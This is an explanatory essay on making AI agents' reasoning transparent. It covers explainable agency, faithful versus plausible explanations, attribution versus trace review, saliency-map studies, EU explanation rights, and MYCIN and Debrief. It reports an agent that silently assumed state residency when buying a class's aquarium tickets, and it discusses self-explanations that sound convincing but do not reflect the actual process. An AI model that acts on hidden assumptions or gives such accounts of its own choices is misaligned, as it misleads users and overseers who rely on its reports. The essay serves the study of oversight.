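# Making the reasoning of AI agents transparent to their users

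## What an agent hides from its user, and what could be shown

An AI agent observes its situation and takes a series of actions towards a goal. Examples include assistants that operate a web browser, programs that write and test software, recommenders and household robots. Users see the result and sometimes the steps, but seldom the reasons. Research on agent transparency develops ways to give users those reasons and to check that what users are told is true.

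Research on making agents transparent belongs to explainable AI, whose best-known methods explain one prediction at a time, such as why a model flagged a payment as fraud. *Explainable Agents and Robots* (Anjomshoae, Najjar et al., 2019) reviewed 62 papers on agents and robots that explain their own behaviour. It called this work goal-driven, to distinguish it from the larger data-driven literature, which traces results back to the input data. One reason it gave for such explanations is that people tend to attribute beliefs and intentions to robots and programs, so a user who gets no explanation makes one up, and the invented explanation may have little to do with what the system is doing.

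### The parts of an agent

When a user asks for tickets, an assistant that runs in a web browser might open the venue's site, read the page, click through to the price list, fill in a form and return a total. At each step, the assistant's state consists of the request, the page now open and whatever it has stored from earlier steps. An action is anything the assistant does in that state, such as clicking a link, running a calculation or sending the user a message. The website then returns an observation, such as a new page or an error, which becomes part of the next state.

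An agent's policy is the rule that determines its action in each situation. In symbols, a policy π maps a state to an action, a = π(s), or to a probability for each possible action. Programmers can write a policy by hand, or a system can learn one from data. In an assistant that runs on a large language model (a neural network that has learned to continue text), the policy results from the model's billions of learned numbers, the developer's standing instructions and the tools the assistant can use, so no single document contains it.

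One complete run of an agent is called a trajectory. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, write it as τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …), a sequence of states, actions and observations that continues to a final state. They contrast it with the older setting of explainable AI, where a model computes y = f(x) and the task is to explain one output y for one input x. An agent's success or failure depends on the whole sequence. If it misreads a price at step three, the total will be wrong even if every later step is correct. Zhu, Gandh and Joshi (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, give this compounding of decisions as one reason why methods for static models fall short for agents. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) adds that an agent stands between its user and outside websites, databases and tools, so an account of its behaviour also has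 to cover what came in from them.

### A price that was right for the request and wrong for the class

*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical teacher who is planning a class trip and asks an agent what aquarium tickets will cost for 50 children aged seven to nine and 6 adults. The teacher gives the ages because younger visitors probably pay less. The agent looks up the prices and returns a total. The teacher reviews the agent's actions, checks the total against the aquarium's website, confirms that it fits the budget, and tells the agent to buy the tickets. When the class arrives, the teacher has to pay a surcharge because the agent had bought the tickets on the assumption that all the children were state residents.

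The total correctly answered the question the teacher typed. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' terms, it was task-valid because it met every condition in the request, but not user-valid because it did not fit what the teacher needed. The task was underspecified, so the agent had to make a choice that the request left open. The teacher foresaw that age would matter but not that residency would. Better models will not remove this difficulty, because an agent cannot learn where the children live by getting better at reading websites. The agent could have asked, but a long task contains many such choices, and a user who must settle all of them might as well do the task alone.

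A study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) closely parallels the story. Twelve employees of a technology firm used a browsing agent to compare family tickets and annual passes for the Seattle Aquarium, and only two noticed that the agent had assumed they lived outside Washington State.

### Where the opacity comes from

In *How the Machine Thinks*, Burrell (2016) distinguished three forms of opacity in systems that filter spam, detect card fraud and score credit. Companies and states deliberately keep some systems secret. Other systems are open to inspection, but most people lack the technical training to read them. Even trained readers struggle to understand some systems, because machine learning produces procedures that weigh a huge number of factors at once, in a form that does not match the scale or the steps of human reasoning.

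A commercial browsing agent is opaque in all of these ways. Its developer may not publish the standing instructions. A teacher would struggle to read its log of page requests. Nobody, including the developer, can tell from the model's learned numbers why the residents' price came out as the default. Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023) argue in *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* that the best strategy for making a system transparent depends on the source of its opacity. For example, publishing the standing instructions would end their secrecy, but publishing the numbers inside a language model would not help the teacher.

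The aquarium case does not fit neatly under any of Burrell's headings. The teacher had the agent's steps, could read them, and needed no knowledge of neural networks to catch the mistake, but had no sign that the price on the screen was one of several. Burrell was writing about classification and ranking, where the person affected usually has not set the task. An agent's user does set the task, and in doing so hands over decisions without knowing that they exist. This source of opacity adds to the ones Burrell described, and full access to the record does not remove it.

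*Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel, 2020) deals with the opacity that troubles even experts, not the kind caused by secrecy or lack of training. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, for example, must trust software to discard all but 100 of some 600 million particle collisions every second. Creel distinguishes three things that such experts may want to know.

Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which a system turns inputs into outputs. Climate models lose functional transparency as modellers add patches that make the program run but have no basis in theory. After enough patches, nobody can say exactly which algorithm the program carries out. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code realises the algorithm. Cosmologists who ran the same model in two standard software packages found coding errors previously unknown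 to their field, although the intended mathematics was clear. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, on particular hardware and with particular data. Cosmic rays that strike a telescope under a high-altitude balloon can flip bits in its memory, and studying the algorithm or the code will not reveal whether this happened on a given flight.

Creel's main claim is that a system can have one of these kinds of transparency without the others. An engineer can trace the response of every unit in a small neural network and still not know what rule the network has learned. For the ticket assistant, functional transparency would mean knowing a rule such as "if the request does not mention residency, use the residents' price". Structural transparency would mean knowing how the model, the instructions and the tool code together produce that rule. Run transparency would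 mean knowing that on this occasion the agent opened a page with two prices and used one of them. Run transparency would have been enough for the teacher, provided that the display drew attention to the second price. A developer who wants to fix the fault needs more, because one run does not show whether the agent always behaves this way.

### What an agent would need in order to explain itself

Creel's experts examine a system from outside. Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, put the burden on the agent. They had in mind a passenger whose self-driving car takes an unfamiliar turn, and a commander whose robot has dropped a high-priority goal to pursue another. Explainable agency, in their usage, is an agent's capacity to explain its decisions and the reasoning behind them, and it takes four abilities:

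- The agent can explain the decisions it made while planning, including the alternatives it considered, its reasons for preferring one, and what it expected from each.
- It can report which actions it carried out, in more or less detail as the listener requires, and relate them to its goals and plans.
- It can explain how events departed from the plan and how it adapted. On request it can also suggest what would have been better in hindsight, and describe what it would have done had other situations arisen.
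- It can put all this in terms that people already use, such as beliefs, goals and activities, whatever the format of its internal data.

To answer questions about its decisions, an agent needs a memory of them. Langley and colleagues want it to record the options and values it considered, and its reasons, when it makes each choice, so that it can draw on that record when it answers later. If the ticket assistant had worked this way, the teacher could have asked which prices it had rejected and learned about the non-residents' rate immediately.

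Langley and colleagues' proposal assumes that an agent plans by searching through possible courses of action, so the options it rejects exist as data. This matters for present systems because a language model that produces its next action directly may never have compared two prices. If so, there is no rejected alternative to retrieve, and anything the agent later writes about its options is a reconstruction. Langley and colleagues also warned that the turn to statistical learning had made explanation harder to support.

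### Five questions a user may ask

More recent work lists what a designer could show. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency in Agentic AI*, include an agent's goals, beliefs, plans, memory, exchanges with tools, policies and outcomes. D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues (2025), in *ADEPTS*, a design framework from Meta, ask that an agent show its inputs, reasoning, plans and past actions in the level of detail that suits oversight. Users, however, come with questions. The aquarium case contains five, and a design that answers one of them well may be useless for the others.

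*What is it doing?* The assistant is reading the price page, or entering 50 children's tickets in a form. A live view of the browser or a plain list of steps shows this, and the teacher in the story could see that much.

Chaduvula and colleagues say the question to ask of an agent is why it took this action now, relative to the alternatives open to it in its current state. The answer depends on which alternative the user has in mind. If a teacher asks why the assistant used the children's rate instead of the adults' rate, the answer is that the children are aged seven to nine. But nothing in the request explains why it chose the residents' rate over the non-residents' rate. A teacher who asks only "why this price?" will probably be told about the children's ages, which is true but unhelpful.

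*What will it do next?* It is about to buy 56 tickets at that price. The user needs to know this before the purchase goes through, while they can still stop it.

*What would it do in another case?* Suppose the teacher had mentioned that half the class lives across the state line, or the site had listed no residents' price. This question is about the agent's policy, so a single trajectory cannot answer it. Someone has to know the rule, or rerun the agent on altered requests and compare the results.

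*What could it have done instead?* The agent could have priced the children as non-residents, given both totals, or asked. This question changes the agent's action in the same situation, to learn what else was possible and what it would have led to. The question about another case, which is easy to confuse with this one, keeps the agent's policy and changes the situation, to learn how the agent responds.

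The teacher needed to know what the agent could have done instead, but had no reason to ask, because a user can't ask why the agent assumed residency without first noticing the assumption. A display of alternatives lets the user see the assumption without having to ask about it. This is the idea behind the path maps that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues propose. In their experiment with 48 people, participants relied less on an extreme result when they could see others. Such a display takes computation and time to read, and somebody must decide which of the many alternatives are worth showing.

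### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can satisfy a user and still be false. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation plausible to the extent that people find it convincing, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the reasoning process that produced the result. A developer can easily produce explanations that are plausible but not faithful, for instance by training a separate text generator on explanations written by people and attaching it to a model. The generator's output will read like a human explanation, but nothing ensures that it reflects how the model made its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg ask what follows when a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes an explanation of this kind for the model's reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation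 may be the worst kind, worse than one that is visibly poor.

Language models make this more pressing because they are good at fluent explanation. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju argued that research on these models had put too much weight on plausibility. They suspected that training on human ratings makes models' explanations of themselves less faithful.

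Asking users whether they like an explanation, or measuring whether it improves their decisions, does not test whether it is faithful to the model's reasoning. People who could judge faithfulness would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Decisions can also improve when the explanations are false. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words on which its answer supposedly depended, but it picks random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would soon do better with this system than without it, because they would trust answers with sensible-looking highlights and distrust the rest, even though every highlight would be a false claim about what produced the answer.

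Researchers cannot observe a model's reasoning directly, so they test for consequences that a faithful explanation should have. If certain words decided the answer, deleting them should change it. If the explanation captures how the model works, a person given only the input and the explanation should be able to predict the output, a test called forward simulation. Each test relies on an assumption about what reasoning is and how it can be detected. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, in which different tests may capture different aspects of it and conclusions vary by task and model.

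Jacovi and Goldberg also recommended against judging explanations as simply faithful or unfaithful. An explanation simplifies and so loses information, which means a determined critic will always find some input on which it departs from the real process. They proposed asking how faithful a method is, for which tasks and inputs, and whether that is enough for the purpose. This seems right, and agents add a further reason for it. "I used the children's rate because the children are aged seven to nine" could be a plausible and entirely faithful explanation of one choice in the trajectory, and the teacher would still have paid the surcharge. An agent makes so many choices that what an explanation leaves out can matter as much as whether what it includes is true.

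### Testing transparency in practice

Transparency should make a difference to what people relying on an agent can do. One test, which Langley and colleagues suggested, is to measure whether people who have interacted with an agent can predict its behaviour in new situations. The teacher would pass if they could say before the run which price the assistant would choose for a request that did not mention residency.

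Another test is whether the user can find the agent's errors. Creel argues that computations often have no independent check, so people can catch an unintended result only if they have access to the process. The teacher, however, could check the total against the aquarium's own website, and it matched. An agent's user must be able to find both factual errors and departures from what the user wanted, and comparing the result with a source catches only the factual errors.

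Users should also be able to contest a choice, which means objecting to it on specific grounds and getting it changed while that is still possible. Creel's discussion of criminal sentencing shows that this can require more than access to the algorithm and the code. Some courts use risk scores that draw on a defendant's prior arrests, and where police arrest people of one race more readily, the scores reflect that bias. A defendant could find nothing to object to in the algorithm or the code, because the grounds for an objection lie in how officials collected the data and how the software used it. In the teacher's case, a line reading "assumes all children are state residents", shown before the purchase and next to a way of changing that assumption, would have been enough.

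An agent can pass one of these tests and fail another. A user may know that an assistant always takes the residents' price but be unable to override it. Passing the tests also doesn't prove that the user has a faithful account of how the agent chooses. Someone who believes that the assistant always looks for the cheapest ticket would have predicted the aquarium purchase correctly, even if it actually took whichever price came first on the page. The same belief would lead to a wrong prediction on a site that lists its most expensive tickets first.

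## Explaining an output and explaining the process that led to it

An output explanation accounts for one answer or prediction, given its input. A process explanation accounts for the steps, goals and choices that led an agent to a result. The best-known methods of explainable AI produce output explanations, but an agent's user often needs a process explanation.

### Dividing an output among its inputs

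Feature attribution starts with a trained model and one input, made up of features such as the words of a job advertisement or the pixels of an image. It gives each feature a share of the output, positive if the feature pushed the output up and negative if it pushed it down. Zhu and colleagues class this as a post hoc technique, meaning that it explains a finished model without altering its internals. Two of the best-known methods, SHAP and LIME, can work without access to those internals, by changing the input and recording what happens to the output.

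Suppose a model estimates the probability that an advertisement is for an IT job, and the text contains two informative words, "software" and "development". The model's estimate is 0.30 with both words removed, 0.80 with only "software", 0.40 with only "development", and 0.96 with both. Adding "software" raises the estimate by 0.50 if it is added first and by 0.56 if second, so SHAP gives it the average, 0.53. "Development" adds 0.10 or 0.16, depending on the order, and gets 0.13. The two shares sum to 0.66, the difference between 0.96 and 0.30. A real text has too many possible orders to try them all, so SHAP implementations usually estimate the averages or use shortcuts that suit the type of model.

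LIME makes many altered copies of the input, collects the model's output for each, and fits a simple weighted sum that approximates the model for inputs close to the original. Each weight serves as the share of the output credited to one part of the input. For images, a saliency map shows similar information in a heat map laid over the picture.

Roughly speaking, all these methods identify which parts of an input changed the output, compared with an input that lacks those parts. This may be enough for someone who wants to know why a model flagged a payment as fraud.

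At each step of an agent's run, its earlier actions have shaped the input. When the ticket assistant from the aquarium story writes its total, an explanation of that step might give the largest shares to the number 50 in the teacher's request and to a child's price that the assistant noted several steps earlier. Both shares could be correct. But the assistant made the choice that cost the teacher money when it noted the residents' price, and an explanation of the last step treats that note as a given input.

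A developer could instead run attribution at every step. It might well highlight the line about residents at the step where the assistant copied the price. Someone would still have to know which step to look at and connect it with the later steps that relied on it. Chaduvula and colleagues accept that step-level attribution can be informative, but only together with the actions available to the agent, the parts of its state that the choice depended on, and a way to combine the explanations of individual steps into an account of the whole run.

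### When the reason lies in the future

Agents also choose actions for the sake of what comes later. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, has a precise vocabulary for this. A reward is a number that the agent receives after an action, high for good results and low for bad ones. The discount, written γ and usually between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. The action value Q is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and follows its policy from then on:

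Q(s, a) = expected value of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

Take an agent with two possible actions and a discount of 0.9. Action A pays 2 now and nothing afterwards. Action B pays nothing now, and at the next step it pays 5 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing. Then:

Q(A) = 2

Q(B) = 0 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0) = 3.6

An agent that picks the action with the highest value picks B, although B brings in nothing at the moment of choice.

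If the current input shows a key and a door, feature attribution might assign 2.4 of the 3.6 to the key and 1.2 to the door. These shares may accurately describe what the estimate depends on, but they don't show that the likely reward is 5, that it is a step away, or that there is a one-in-five chance of getting nothing. An action certain to bring a reward of 4 at the next step also has a value of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, and its shares could be identical, even though a cautious user would want to tell the two actions apart.

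Q is calculated from the current state, so the state must contain whatever determines its value, as a defender of attribution could point out. But the user needs to know what Q estimates. An explanation such as "B will probably bring 5 at the next step, which outweighs 2 now" gives them a claim they can dispute. With the other figures unchanged, B is the better action only while its chance of bringing 5 exceeds 2 ÷ (0.9 × 5), or about 44%. A user who has reason to put that chance at 30% should overrule the agent, but they could not have learned this from an attribution that divided Q's value of 3.6 between a key and a door.

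Giving the better explanation is harder than the example suggests. Many learned agents store only the estimate 3.6, or only a preference for B, without recording the 5 and the 0.8. A developer then has to recover the expected future, for instance by running the agent forward many times in a simulator. Reward decomposition, a method for explaining learned policies, splits Q into parts by type of reward instead of by input feature.

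### Saliency maps of game-playing agents

Researchers who trained neural networks to play Atari video games were among the first to apply attribution to agents. The network serves as the policy, taking in the screen and producing a score for each possible action. To make a saliency map, a researcher blurs part of the image or masks an object and measures how much the scores change. Other versions calculate the network's sensitivity to each pixel directly. When the maps are played back over a whole game, the bright regions give a strong impression of what the agent is attending to.

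In the game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Trained agents sometimes open a tunnel through the wall, which lets the ball reach the top layers. This became one of the best-known examples of a strategy that a network learned for itself. Saliency maps highlight the area around the tunnel, so it is natural to conclude that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels.

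Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) tested that conclusion in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. They used Toybox, a version of the Atari games whose internal state researchers can edit, to move the bricks and the tunnel sideways. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the bright region should have moved with the tunnel and stayed about as bright. Instead, it faded when they moved the bricks left and grew stronger when they moved them right. Because the paddle had been on the right, they also moved the paddle and the ball to the left, but the original pattern still did not return. The brightness had depended heavily on where the tunnel was on the screen.

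Atrey and colleagues ran their other tests on Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The score displayed on the screen was often as bright on the maps as the player's own figure, which suggested that the agent used it to choose its moves. They altered the displayed score in four ways. They froze it, counted it down, reset it to zero at intervals, or replaced it with random numbers. These alterations hurt the agent's performance to different degrees, but the brightness of the score changed in almost the same way each time. Changes in brightness correlated only weakly with changes in reward (between 0.04 and 0.27), so somebody looking at the maps could not have told which alteration would hurt the agent most.

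Enemies near the player also seemed brighter than distant ones, which suggested that the agent had learned to notice approaching danger. But measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relation between distance and brightness, and moving the enemies nearer or farther made almost no difference.

Such readings were common in the research literature. Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims about agents' behaviour based on saliency maps in 11 of a pool of 90 papers. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of what the agent had learned, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some claims were hard to test, such as one that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

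A map can still correctly show that a patch of the screen affects the agent's next action, which is an output explanation. "The agent aims at tunnels" is a process explanation, and it came from the researchers, not the maps. Even the output explanation needs care, because blurring a patch can create a screen that the game would never produce, and the network's response to such a screen may mean little. A map of one frame also cannot show which distant reward an action serves. Such rewards matter to these agents, which were trained with a discount factor of 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away still counts for about 37% of its full value.

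The study covered two simple games and one type of network, so it gives no error rate for saliency maps in general, let alone for today's agents. Its recommendation is less dated than the systems it examined. Atrey and colleagues advised using the maps to suggest hypotheses, then changing the agent's situation to test them.

### Attribution against trace review

Chaduvula and colleagues extended the question to language-model agents. They compared attribution with a review of the execution trace, the stored record of an agent's messages, tool calls, results and errors.

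They began with a task that suits attribution, sorting online job postings into IT and non-IT. They applied attribution to two small models and measured how stable the explanations were by checking whether the features kept the same order of importance when the input changed slightly. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.86 for logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted word counts, and 0.61 for a small neural network.

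The 0.86 therefore belongs to the more transparent of two simple models. It also measures stability, not faithfulness. For example, a method that always ranked words alphabetically would be perfectly stable without explaining anything.

For agents they used two sets of test tasks. TAU-bench Airline contains 50 customer-service tasks in which an agent searches for, rebooks or cancels flights through software tools. OpenAI's o4-mini model ran the agent. AssistantBench contributed 33 open-ended tasks on the web, which an agent running on GPT-4.1 attempted. Another model, GPT-5, then judged each trace without knowing whether the run had succeeded. It recorded whether the agent had violated any of six requirements:

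- keeping its actions in line with the user's goal
- following a coherent plan
- choosing suitable tools
- calling the tools correctly
- keeping consistent track of the state of the task
- noticing errors and recovering from them

On the airline tasks, losing track of the state had the strongest link with failure. An agent does this when, for example, it keeps acting on a condition that no longer holds. The judge found this fault in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. Runs with the fault succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs without it. Chaduvula and colleagues describe a slow kind of failure in which each early step looks reasonable while the agent's understanding of the task becomes less accurate, until a final tool call does damage the agent cannot undo.

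This is a plausible mechanism that an explanation of the last output would miss. But the numbers are small. The percentages correspond to 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, whereas the paper's overall results list 22 failures and 28 successes. The pattern also did not hold for the web tasks, where the judge found the same fault in 45% of failed runs and in one of the two successful runs. Poor choice of tools stood out there, appearing in 48% of the failures and in neither success, but two successes are too few to support a comparison.

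Unexpectedly, incorrect tool calls on the airline tasks were more common in successful runs (45%) than in failed ones (32%). Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that these were minor errors that the agent could recover from, perhaps because it was attempting more complex operations. A user who saw such errors in a trace might well lose confidence in a run that was going to succeed.

For the comparison, they turned each airline run into six yes-or-no values, one for each requirement. They trained a logistic regression to predict from these values whether the run had succeeded, and applied SHAP to it. Alignment with the user's goal was the most influential, with an average share of 0.47, followed by state tracking and correct tool calls, both at 0.42. They concluded that attribution can summarise what is associated with failure across many runs but cannot locate the failure in a particular run,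 whereas trace review can.

The comparison between the methods was not fair. SHAP received only six values that the judge had extracted from the agent's trace, with no information about when anything happened, so it could not have found the faulty step. The tests also differed. Attribution was tested for stability on the job postings, while trace review was tested for association with failure. Nobody measured how often the judge identified the right step. Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that a model's judgements introduce subjectivity and that their results are mainly correlational.

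A fairer experiment would use runs in which researchers had planted a known fault, such as an outdated booking date in the agent's notes. One group would get attributions for every tool call, showing which parts of the agent's context had influenced it. Another would get the trace with the judge's comments. The experimenters would measure how often and how quickly each group found the fault. Attribution might do quite well, since an outdated date that drove a booking should receive a large share of the attribution at that step.

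The case against relying on output explanations for agents therefore rests more on the argument about sequences than on this experiment. Trace review is also incomplete, since it can show that the agent used an outdated date but not what in the model led it to do so. Chaduvula and colleagues propose a package that would accommodate both approaches, with an explanation, the evidence from the run that supports it, and a check on its reliability, such as replaying the run. Explanations built from traces have since become their own line of research.

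### Procedure and result in European law

European courts and legislators have faced the same distinction in dealing with automated decisions about people. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people in CK's position to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet Austria had not provided it. The court responsible for enforcing that decision then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the company had to do in practice.

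The CJEU issued the judgment, in case C-203/22, in February 2025. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm is neither concise nor intelligible to the recipient. The court added that it could be appropriate to explain how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

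The word "actually" means that the account must be faithful, not merely plausible. The court's suggestion about different data, however, describes an output explanation, since it relates changes in the input to changes in the result. The ruling therefore allows for output explanations as a way of making the procedure understandable.

CK's case also shows how explaining the score alone could be insufficient. The blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that CK's credit score was good. If so, showing how much each piece of CK's data contributed to the score would have explained the good score but not the refusal. CK needed to know how an assessment based on those data had led to a refusal.

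Companies often object that such explanations would reveal trade secrets. The CJEU did not accept this as a general exemption. A company that raises the objection must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a related right. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from a high-risk AI system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. *Article 86*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, entitles that person to clear and meaningful explanations of "the role of the AI system in the decision ...", which concerns process, and "the main elements of the decision taken", which is closer to an output explanation.

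The right has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. Legislators postponed other parts of the Act shortly before then. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law site, delays Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as employment, education and access to essential services. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so its date did not change. But it covers only high-risk systems. The postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, as FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) points out, so it is unclear how much practical force the right has before December 2027.

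The article also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, argues that the article may have little practical effect alongside the GDPR. Neither right would have helped the teacher with the aquarium tickets, because both serve people an organisation has made a decision about, not people who have given an agent a task. The EU's Digital Services Act has separate transparency rules for recommender systems.

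### When an output explanation is enough

A good objection is that many tasks consist of a single decision that the user can check. Someone sorting job postings with a model's help sees the label "IT" and the highlighted words "software" and "network", reads the posting, and agrees or disagrees within seconds. No earlier action by the model shaped the posting, which contains everything the user needs to judge the label. A longer account of how the model reached its label would take time to read without changing the user's judgment. Chaduvula and colleagues themselves regard attribution as reliable when a task fits its assumptions.

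Explaining the output is enough for many of the steps an agent takes. For example, an assistant that handles a company's mail may have to decide whether an attached file is an invoice, and highlighting the amount due and the account number is enough to explain that decision. Asking for the agent's goals and alternatives at every such step would make it hard to find the few choices that deserve attention.

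Both conditions have to hold, however. CK faced a single decision but could not check it, because only Dun & Bradstreet had the procedure. The choice between actions A and B is also a single decision, but the user needs the forecast to judge it. The aquarium total appeared to meet both conditions but depended on a choice at an earlier step. Users cannot be expected to work out which of an agent's steps need more than an output explanation, so the developer has to decide this when designing what the agent displays.

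## Explanations built from explicit goals, beliefs and plans

A process explanation is easiest to produce when an agent already stores its goals, beliefs and plans as statements that people can read. The agent uses those statements directly to choose its actions, so a developer can show them to the user instead of reconstructing the reasoning afterwards. Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, argues that explanations should give insight into why an agent acted, and that opaque policies learned from large training sets cannot provide it. Researchers have been building agents and advisers with readable reasoning since the 1970s, so there is enough experience to judge how much a readable record explains.

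### How MYCIN answered "why" and "how"

MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s, advised doctors on which bacteria might be causing an infection and which drugs to give. Its medical knowledge consisted of if-then rules that its developers wrote with specialists. One rule concludes that an organism is probably *Neisseria* if it is spherical and gram-negative (the result of a staining test). The rule has a certainty of 0.8, where 1 means definite.

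MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it gathered the rules that could identify one and tried to establish their conditions. A condition could become a new goal with its own rules, and when the program needed a fact about the patient, it asked the doctor.

A doctor using MYCIN could respond to a question by typing WHY. In an example from *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, the question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. WHY displays the rule that MYCIN is trying to apply. MYCIN already has the organism's stain, shape and oxygen needs, and under the rule, if the infection also began outside hospital, the organism probably belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae. A second WHY displays the rule one level up, which uses the family to identify the organism. The doctor can also type HOW to move down a level and see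 the basis for a finding. For the oxygen finding, MYCIN names the rule it used. For the stain, it replies that the doctor supplied the result in answer to question 11.

MYCIN drew these answers from a history tree, an early kind of execution trace. Each goal's entry recorded the questions asked, the rules tried and why any of them failed. The tree also helped MYCIN explain why it had not reached a particular conclusion. The program looked up the rules that would have led to that conclusion and reported what had blocked them.

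These explanations were about as faithful as explanations can be, because the program displayed an English translation of the rule it had run. But Scott and colleagues said that printing the rules is enough only if the rules themselves adequately show why the program acted.

### What the rules left out

The condition often failed, as Clancey explained in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article. He had built a program called GUIDON to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules, and was surprised by how little MYCIN's explanations helped students.

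One of MYCIN's rules prevented it from prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth, but MYCIN did not contain this reason, so users could not get it however many times they asked WHY. The omission made no difference to ordinary prescriptions. But a doctor who knows the reason also knows when to break the rule, for example when the infection could kill the child and stained teeth are the lesser harm.

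Clancey called such medical grounds *support*. The rules also lacked a *strategy*, a plan for taking up goals and questions in a sensible order. Under another rule, certain bacteria are more likely if the patient is over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition only stops the program from asking about a child's drinking, but it looks just like the medical evidence beside it. A doctor usually has a reason for asking one question before another, but MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order. It might ask about alcohol before steroids only because somebody had entered the alcohol rule first.

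The third element Clancey found missing was *structure*, the classifications that let a strategy find the right rules. For example, a program cannot follow the strategy "consider common causes first" without a record of which causes are common. MYCIN's knowledge base did not record even that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

Clancey and a colleague rebuilt the rules as a new system, NEOMYCIN, which stored the strategy and the classifications separately. They spent many hours with the original authors working out what each condition was for. Practising doctors could not always supply the missing reasons, since they often struggled to say why rules they believed and followed were correct.

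MYCIN's trace was faithful even though it left out bones and teeth, because they played no part in any of its consultations. If a developer adds the sentence about teeth to the display, users learn why the rule exists, not what the program did. Users may need both, but only the record of the run can be checked against the run. A stored justification can be false without affecting the program's advice. Clancey gives the example of medical students who learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis because bacteria eat glucose. Biologists have since discredited the explanation, although it still helps students remember a correct rule.

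In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey stood by the division into strategy, structure and support, but no longer treated a justification as an objective record of why a rule is correct. He thought a better name was "design rationale", an account of how the previous version had fallen short in use.

### Rerunning a decision to find its causes

A trace can also contain too much detail. Johnson (1994), in *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves*, worked with a simulated fighter pilot whose rules fired more than 6,000 times in a typical run. Johnson thought that traces of rules usually made poor explanations because they were full of programming details and gave few reasons. Johnson's alternative, a system called Debrief, finds the causes of a decision by experiment.

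Suppose that the simulated pilot has attacked another aircraft, and a trainee selects the line "I started using my weapons" from a summary of the mission. Debrief then goes through four steps:

1. It recalls the situation in which the pilot made the decision, as a set of separate facts.
2. It reruns the decision on a copy of that situation, disconnected from the flight simulator, to check that the pilot chooses the same action.
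3. It removes one fact at a time and reruns the decision. If the pilot now chooses something else, the fact mattered.
4. It reports the facts that mattered, and can add an action that the pilot would have taken in slightly different circumstances.

In this case Debrief needed seven reruns with altered situations. The decision depended partly on three facts: the other aircraft was known to be hostile, the rules of engagement permitted an attack, and the pilot had chosen an interception path. Debrief also learned from each explanation, so it needed fewer reruns to explain similar decisions later.

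Atrey and colleagues later recommended the same kind of test for saliency maps. Debrief needs only a readable description of the situation and the ability to repeat the decision. Because it doesn't have to read the pilot's rules, the idea could extend to agents whose decision procedure nobody can read.

Removing facts one at a time can miss relevant facts, however. If either of two radar reports would have been enough to identify the aircraft as hostile, removing one would not change the identification, so Debrief would report neither. Langley points out that Johnson's pilot followed knowledge supplied by its developers instead of making its own plans, and that its explanations linked actions to objectives without giving reasons for preferring one course of action to another.

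### From a tree of goals to one sentence

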